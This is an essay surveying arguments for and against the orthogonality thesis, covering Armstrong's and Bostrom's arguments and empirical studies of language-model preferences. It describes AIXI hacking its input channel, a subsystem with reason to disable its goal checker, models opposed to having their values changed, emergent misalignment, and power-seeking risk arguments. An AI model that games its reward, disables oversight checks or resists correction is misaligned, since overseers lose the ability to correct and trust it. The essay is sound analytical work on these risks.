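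This works only if a good design exists. A critic who thinks that no efficient physical agent can have goal G will expect the designer to search every possibility and find only poor designs. The designer might also choose an efficient agent that has some other final goal and pursues G only as a means, as an employee does a job for wages. The thought experiment makes it easier to imagine that the restricted thesis is true, but does not establish it.

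Armstrong also lists what critics would have to believe about G. The first item is that no efficient real-world algorithm can have that goal. Others are that no training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with goal G, and that a human society would fail to design one even if it tried for a million years. He acknowledges that these claims all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. A comment on the draft noted that they are strong claims to make about a goal picked in advance, but that a critic says only that some such goal exists, which is much easier to believe. Armstrong's thesis covers "more or less any" goal, so it can tolerate a few exceptions, and the critic would need to find a large class of them.

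### Can AIXI have any goal?

Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-type designs such as AIXI-tl can care only about direct functions of their sense data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to make AIXI-tl care about creating huge diamonds. If engineers rewarded it whenever a camera showed a diamond, it would have reason to make the camera show diamonds, which it could do by putting a photograph of one in front of the lens. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) makes the same point, saying that AIXI, given the chance, would hack its input channel to observe good things instead of making them happen.

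Armstrong wrote in his draft that AIXI works with any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximize only a sensory reward, and Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction. In the published article, he wrote "reward signal" instead and added that any measurable goal can be paired with one. But pairing a goal with a reward does not make that goal the agent's final goal, because an agent rewarded for diamonds may want only the reward.

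Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since widened the range of goals in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the agent's history, and prove that an optimal policy exists. They require continuity because some goals have no optimal policy without it. For example, an agent that gets a utility of 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t* can always do better by waiting one more step, but gets nothing if it waits forever. A history still contains only what the agent does and perceives, so a diamond it never perceives cannot affect its utility.

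A utility function could instead apply to the agent's simulation of the world. *Save the princess* raises the objection that this fails if the world is at least as complex as the agent, because then none of the agent's hypotheses contains the world's true state.

AIXI thus shows that one extremely capable design could have many goals about its own experience, but not that it could have "more or less any" final goal. Yudkowsky does not count this against the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis requires only that some possible agent has a given goal, not that every design can accommodate it. Armstrong's second candidate is a supercomputer outside the universe that computes the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. It could count real diamonds if someone defined "diamond" in physical terms, but like AIXI, it cannot be built.

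### Step 2: human-level AI

Armstrong next assumes that we can build an AI that does any task at least as well as an average human. We could clearly give many different goals to an AI that follows decision theory and chooses the plan *p* with the highest expected utility, Σ P(*o* | *p*) × U(*o*).

Suppose the machine manages a dam for a year. It predicts a 60% chance of a wet year and a 40% chance of a dry one, and it has three plans.

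| Plan | Wet year | Dry year | Expected electricity | Expected salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the turbines at full flow | 100 GWh, 2,000 salmon | 50 GWh, 500 salmon | 80 GWh | 1,400 |
| Release extra water in spring | 60 GWh, 9,000 salmon | 30 GWh, 4,000 salmon | 48 GWh | 7,000 |
| Store water until summer | 80 GWh, 5,000 salmon | 70 GWh, 1,000 salmon | 76 GWh | 3,400 |

If U counts gigawatt-hours, the machine runs the turbines at full flow, because that has the highest score, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. If U counts salmon, it releases extra water in spring, which scores 0.6 × 9,000 + 0.4 × 4,000 = 7,000. The forecasts and the rule are the same in both cases, and only the utility function has changed.

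Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true of machines with this design, since programmers can substitute any utility function. They must be able to write the function, though, and one that counts salmon is much easier to write than one that measures justice.

Human-level AI may not have this design. *Orthogonality is expensive* presents the view that full generality requires prohibitive resources, so designs that fully separate goals from intelligence are one extreme and not the default. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation of intelligence and values highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, which makes its intelligence "inherently value-laden". These are good reasons to doubt that every AI will have a detachable utility function, but they do not show that few goals are possible, because minds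 that mix goals with reasoning could still differ greatly in their goals.

Armstrong himself notes that neural networks and humans lack a separate utility function, and he offers several other ways to vary an AI's goals.

**Copying human goals.** Armstrong argues that we could build an AI with a goal similar to any that a human has had. This is clearest for a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind. Human goals already vary widely, since humans include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. Designers could widen the range by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behavior, or by editing a charity worker's mind so that paperclips replace saving lives as the goal. Armstrong concedes that the editing is more speculative. A commenter on the draft objected that some people with strong compulsions would rather not have them, so the compulsions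 may not be final goals. Armstrong replied that he needed only some genuine examples.

**Turning instrumental goals into final ones.** People will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the gun does not make them less intelligent. Their final goal is to survive, and doing what the gunman demands becomes an instrumental goal. Armstrong proposes building an AI that contains both gunman and hostage. A simple program would check progress towards some goal, such as building cars, and punish or erase the rest of the system for failing. The rest would be a human-level AI that valued its own survival above everything else. By Armstrong's test, the whole system has the goal of building cars, since it ends up building them from many starting points. But the threatened part would have reason to disable the checker, so the goal might not last. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike AI would come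 to adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages side with their captors.

Two AIs with different goals could negotiate a joint goal and work as one system. Designers could also build an "anti-agent" that, like a person seeking revenge, aims only to frustrate another agent.

Armstrong thinks we could almost certainly use these methods to give a human-level AI any goal humans can understand. Emulation is the best support for this claim, because we know human minds with human goals are possible. The other methods allow for stranger goals, but he describes them only in outline, and the gunman method works only for goals a program can measure.

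### Step 3: superintelligence

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superintelligence. Humans would create a superintelligence by some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might be unable to produce certain goals. He distinguishes two opposing claims:

- **Incompleteness:** no superintelligence that humans design could have a goal from certain large categories.
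- **Convergence:** all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of current human motivations.

Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, but people who say that a superintelligence would be moral usually have convergence in mind. The draft defined incompleteness as the claim that there are "some goals" we could not give a superintelligence. Armstrong changed this to "large categories of goals", which is harder for his opponents to prove but properly contradicts a thesis about "more or less any" goal.

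Armstrong's main argument against convergence concerns designers who try to preserve their goals. A designer, human or machine, who wants G and can build a superintelligence will want it to have goal G too, since a superintelligence without that goal would be less likely to achieve G. If G is immoral and the designer suspects that intelligent machines tend to become moral, the designer will do everything possible to prevent this. The convergence claim implies that for the vast majority of goals, every such attempt would fail, even when the designers know about the danger, which Armstrong finds very unlikely. He adds that if designers do fail, accidents and bugs could just as well widen the range of goals as narrow it.

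The argument shows that many designers would resist convergence, but not that they would succeed. One commenter on the draft suggested that they might fail if an AI needs "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond some threshold, and that same ability reliably leads it to adopt one particular goal. Designers could then preserve their original goal only by keeping the AI below the threshold. Armstrong called this an extraordinary claim and asked why philosophical ability should lead to a shared goal when nobody would expect mathematical ability to. The commenter answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness and might reject arbitrary goals. Another participant replied that an agent with a definite goal would not achieve it any better by giving it up for being arbitrary. That is a good reply if the agent already has a definite goal, but the commenter doubted that humans do. Armstrong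 said he aimed to show that convergence is very unlikely, not impossible.

Armstrong acknowledges that his argument works less well against incompleteness, because it is easier to believe that designers cannot reach certain kinds of goal than that they all end up with the same few. Yudkowsky attributes an example to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. When a powerful AI retrains itself, it may be able to check only goals that are direct functions of sense data. Those goals might survive the retraining while others, perhaps including human-friendly ones, might not. Christiano reportedly gave this a significant probability but did not think it was the most likely outcome.

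### The oracle argument

Armstrong's other main argument starts from an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world.

1. Suppose that someone can build an oracle.
2. Connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which step 2 says we can build.
3. The human-level AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, and picks the action that best achieves G.
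4. The combined system is a superintelligence with goal G.

So if we could not build a superintelligence with goal G, we could not build an oracle either. In the dam example, the oracle would supply the forecasts and the human-level AI would supply the utility function. Armstrong adds that any superintelligence must already be able to predict the results of its actions. His opponents would have to say that only machines with certain goals can have this general skill, and that a machine would lose it if its goals changed.

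The difficulty is in step 3. A human-level AI can ask only about plans that it thinks of, and a superintelligence would presumably think of better ones. The human-level AI also couldn't ask about every possible plan, since a plan with just forty yes-or-no decisions has more than a trillion versions. The combined system would therefore be superhuman at prediction but perhaps not at planning. The problem would largely disappear if the oracle could also answer "Which plan would produce the most salmon?", but that is a stronger assumption, because the oracle would then do most of the planning for any goal someone named. Opponents of the thesis could also deny that a superintelligence would answer questions whose purpose it disapproved of.

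Armstrong's remaining arguments are that a committee of human-level AIs could supervise a superintelligence, that we could reward a moral superintelligence for a day's work and then switch it off, and that we could trade with a superintelligence whose goals concern only a fictional world.

### Existence, construction and the burden of proof

Armstrong's stated aim in the draft was modest. He wanted to force people who assume that a smart AI would work out the right morality to give positive arguments for this view. The article does well by that standard, and several of its arguments serve only that aim. The list of claims about G and the argument from designers show how much critics must explain, but neither gives an example of an agent with a given goal.

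Other parts of the argument support stronger conclusions. AIXI and the expected-utility rule exactly describe agents that can be given many different goals, so they support the claim that such agents are possible in principle. However, AIXI cannot be built in practice, and the rule does not specify how to make good forecasts. The emulation, gunman and oracle arguments concern agents we could build, but Armstrong assumes the technology that each one requires. He admits that he has not proved the thesis for such agents.

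Armstrong's choice of target is also open to objection. The convergence claim is that *all* superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a few goals, so a single exception refutes it. Suppose humans eventually built a thousand superintelligences, of which 950 cared about human welfare and the other fifty had various strange goals. The convergence claim would be false and Armstrong's arguments could all be sound, yet goals would still have converged strongly in practice. He argues against a convergence that is both strong and necessary, but people who expect smart machines to be kind may believe only in a strong tendency.

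In the draft, Armstrong predicted that on the eve of the first AIs the thesis would "have pretty much collapsed". He reasoned that we could still in theory build an AI with any goal, but we would know enough about the methods and the designers to expect particular goals, either the intended ones or ones resulting from specific mistakes. He dropped this passage from the published article, where he says instead that the thesis is relevant to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they will have to work carefully to instill the goals they want.

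## Possible goals and likely goals

If Bostrom and Armstrong are right, a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. How likely it is to have a harmful one is a separate matter, and people who discuss the orthogonality thesis often run together three claims:

- **Possibility:** a highly intelligent agent with a harmful goal could exist.
- **Substantial chance:** there is a serious probability that a highly intelligent AI that people actually build will have a harmful goal.
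- **Independence:** knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us nothing about its goals.

In a hypothetical world, A, 99 of 100 highly intelligent agents are benevolent, as are 50 of 100 less intelligent agents. The one highly intelligent agent that is not benevolent is enough to make the possibility claim true. The independence claim is false, because intelligence predicts goals well. An agent picked at random from the 200 has a 74.5% probability of being benevolent, and learning that it is highly intelligent raises that probability to 99%. We can compare this world with two others.

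| World | Benevolent, out of 100 highly intelligent agents | Benevolent, out of 100 less intelligent agents | Does intelligence predict benevolence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 50 | Yes |
| B | 99 | 99 | No |
| C | 50 | 50 | No |

Harmful superintelligences are possible in all three worlds. Intelligence is independent of benevolence in both B and C, yet a highly intelligent agent is fifty times as likely to be harmful in C as in B. Independence therefore does not make harmful goals likely, since their likelihood depends on how common such goals are. Even the 1% chance in A and B might count as substantial if one harmful superintelligence could kill everyone.

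### Which claim Bostrom makes

Bostrom claims only that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible "in principle", and a footnote specifies that he means "logically possible". He adds there that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for people who knew how to make the machine intelligent.

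Bostrom also denies that the thesis makes superintelligent machines unpredictable. If the designers are competent, we can predict a machine's goal from what they want it to do. If they copy a human brain, the machine may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. We can also predict some instrumental goals without knowing the final goal. The link between designers and goals could even make the independence claim false. If only very careful companies managed to build the most intelligent machines, high intelligence would be evidence of good goals without causing them.

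The thesis's name and the phrase "freely vary" can nevertheless lead people to read it as a claim of independence, because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. Even careful summaries can blur the difference. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* first describes the thesis as roughly the claim that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, but then uses a much weaker version. Someone who believes the independence claim may reason that only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will almost certainly be deadly. That conclusion would follow only if AI developers picked goals at random from all possible goals.

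Bostrom separately says that it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates the digits of pi than one with humanlike values. He repeats the point in his 2014 book and infers that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may have some such simple goal. These claims about ease and likelihood do not follow from the orthogonality thesis, which does not address what is easy to build.

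The remark is plausible if programmers have to write the goal in code, since simple goals are easier to write. It is less plausible for language models, which learn from a great deal of human writing. They pick up many human concerns without anyone specifying them, and making one care only about pi might take special effort. Ease is also only one influence on what people build. Cars would be easier to build without brakes, but manufacturers include them because customers want to be able to stop.

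### Yudkowsky's strong form

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong form. He imagines aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. We could estimate how many each plan would produce, search for better plans, and still remember to eat.

The weak form says that because the problem of how to make paperclips is solvable, some possible agent solves it without being paid, simply because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need be no more complicated than the task of working out how to make them, and need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to something a paid agent would see. Some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but payment would not help an agent achieve those either,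 so they are no objection to the strong form.

The strong form would be false if unpaid agents were always at a disadvantage. For example, a mind might keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only if it had a defect that kept it from noticing how pointless they are and that also limited its intelligence. A superintelligence working for the aliens' money would not have this defect and would make more paperclips. The strong form would also be false if agents with non-benevolent goals had special trouble preserving those goals or designing successors that share them. Yudkowsky accepts that these would be counterexamples, because he means the claim to be true in practice, not by definition.

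The story of the aliens shows that planning to make paperclips is easy, but it is less convincing about what happens to the goal as the agent becomes more intelligent. Suppose we invent a paperclip one atom thick. If aliens are paying us, we can ask them whether it counts, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask. It has to extend its concept of a paperclip, and its existing goal may not settle how. A more intelligent agent will discover more of these cases and may decide them differently. Intelligence would then change an agent's goals without leading every agent to the same goal. Two paperclip maximizers might fill space with quite different objects, and neither would have become moral. This possibility is compatible with the weak form of the thesis, but it casts doubt on the strong form's separation between having a goal and working out how to achieve it.

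The online essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objects to the strong form on other grounds. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, evolution favors those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent, understanding more of the world and keeping their options open. If agents converge on anything, it argues, it will be "intelligence optimization itself" rather than human morality or paperclips. This is partly right, because an agent that spends half its resources on paperclips will grow more slowly than a rival that invests everything in better computers. But a patient paperclip maximizer could also invest everything in computers until it had beaten its rivals, and then make its paperclips, so competition would favor patience but not any particular final goal.

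### Does learning to think teach morality?

The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), suggests that moral learning and general learning may depend on each other. If so, nobody could easily remove a machine's sensitivity to ethical concerns without seriously damaging its general intelligence. His evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. As Dung points out, Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his suggestion is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. But if it is right, independence is false and harmful superintelligences are less likely.

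Dung again replies that a machine could understand morality without caring about it. This doesn't fully answer Railton, who defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a capacity to "detect and respond appropriately" to them. An agent that sees suffering and ignores it lacks that capacity. Dung also says that psychopaths may be real amoralists. But if they tend to have other cognitive deficits, as Railton's evidence suggests, they are poor examples of intact intelligence without moral motivation. Still, even if moral and general learning are linked in human children, they may not be in machines, which learn in very different ways.

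*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a more general reason to expect intelligence and values to be linked. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a poisonous berry before it can die from it, so the dislike stands in for natural selection. Values like this also direct an animal's attention, and the paper argues that any intelligence needs something similar because there are too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves in each of about 60 turns faces 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. Language models avoid this problem by continuing a text in ways that resemble human writing, and so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. According to the paper, a language model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, however intelligent it was.

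Chess programs, however, beat the best human players without examining nearly 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, because they use shortcuts that serve the goal of winning. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to catch salmon must track the river's temperature but can ignore whether the fishing quotas are fair. An intelligent agent must disregard most possibilities, but not necessarily the immoral ones. Facts about animals or language models could not refute the orthogonality thesis either, because it requires only that one agent with a given goal be possible. The paper is more persuasive about which goals are likely. If developers continue to train their most capable systems on human writing, we should expect humanlike values much more often than the range of possible minds would suggest.

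### Choosing the reward

Dung argues that current training methods already show the independence of goals and abilities. Developers train most advanced AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The developers choose the reward. His argument has three steps:

1. Developers can train a system to become excellent at obtaining more or less any reward.
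2. In a sense of "goal" that refers to patterns of behavior, the reward determines the system's final goal.
3. A system's final goal is therefore independent of its skill at achieving goals.

The first step has exceptions. A system that almost never receives a reward, for example, has almost nothing to learn from. Dung also leaves open whether every reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A system rewarded only for its score in one video game might become superhuman at that game and learn nothing about chemistry or persuasion. If only rich and varied rewards produce general intelligence, general intelligence places some limits on goals.

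The second step is more doubtful, because a system may acquire a goal other than its reward, just as a dog that gets a biscuit for fetching a ball may end up loving the game. Dung's argument supports the possibility claim, at least for systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning. It only weakly supports the claim that there is a substantial chance of harm, since developers who can choose almost any reward can also choose a good one.

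### What trained models prefer

Researchers have recently begun to measure what language models prefer and whether more capable models prefer the same things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. They then estimated an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*² for each outcome, using a model in which the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

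Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utility of *x* is 1 higher than that of *y*, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. More capable models' preferences were also more alike, which is evidence against independence. Part of this convergence could be an artifact, because less capable models answered less consistently, which would make their measured preferences look less alike even if their underlying preferences were the same. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converged because developers trained them on overlapping data. If so, intelligence is correlated with preferences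 in today's models but does not cause them, and a superintelligence trained on different data might have different preferences.

The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested did not converge on benevolence. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to having their values changed. When the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Developers can therefore alter a model's preferences deliberately, which supports the possibility claim for at least a modest range of preferences.

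What a model says it prefers may not affect what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, partly avoided this problem by making 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. In another, they chose between professional tasks from different economic sectors.

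The models ranked ten kinds of question similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between two models' rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Nearly all liked questions that let them write what they tend to write when given a free choice, and all avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. They agreed less about professional tasks, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 and a few pairs close to zero. On those tasks, models tended to agree with others of similar strength. Agreement also depends on the subject. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examined investment choices and found that models chose quite consistently, but their estimated risk preferences varied almost fourfold between model families.

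Wang and colleagues also offered models a shorter or longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, so capability again predicts a preference. The result fits poorly with Dung's view that the reward determines the goal, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The preference may come from human writing, since people dislike tedious work too.

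Preferences learned from human writing can also be fragile. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies models that become misaligned across a broad range of questions after further training on a narrow task. The effect was uneven, and the models' internal activity before this training partly predicted which answers would go wrong. This supports the idea that models people actually build have a substantial chance of behaving harmfully, and it weakens the claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models will give ethical answers by default. But the models did not acquire goals at random, since the pattern was partly predictable.

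None of these experiments identifies a final goal. A model might avoid tedious tasks because it dislikes them, because it expects to make mistakes, or because it is imitating people who avoid them. If we treat the models' preferences as a rough guide to their goals, the results are evidence against the independence claim for today's models, but they are hardly evidence against the possibility claim, because a few dozen models built by similar methods are a tiny sample of possible minds.

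### What the thesis adds to arguments about risk

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* sets out an argument for catastrophic risk in which the orthogonality thesis is one premise among several:

1. Agents with most possible final goals have some reason to seek power.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee a final goal that would remove this tendency, such as an aversion to power. This is the orthogonality thesis.
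3. Giving an AI the values we want is difficult, or at least it is difficult to be confident of success before releasing it.
4. An AI with superhuman abilities that seeks power could be catastrophic for humanity.
5. Therefore creating such an AI is dangerous.

The thesis rules out dismissing the danger on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be good. It does not support the premise that AI systems will be hard to align, on which much of the argument depends. The paper defends only a version of the first premise, and its author is unsure whether alignment will be hard.

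Even the first premise is about possible goals. The paper makes "most" precise by assuming that an agent's utility function is randomly generated, so that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. An outcome in which humans flourish is then no more likely to be the agent's favorite than one in which they all die. The paper uses this assumption to represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants. But we know something about the training data, rewards and measured preferences of the systems that companies build, and this knowledge could make the danger look smaller or larger than the random model suggests.

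Yudkowsky gives two practical reasons for discussing the thesis, and neither depends on the independence claim. The first is that people can build a nice AI. The second is that they could fail, and the AI would not then decide to be nice on its own.
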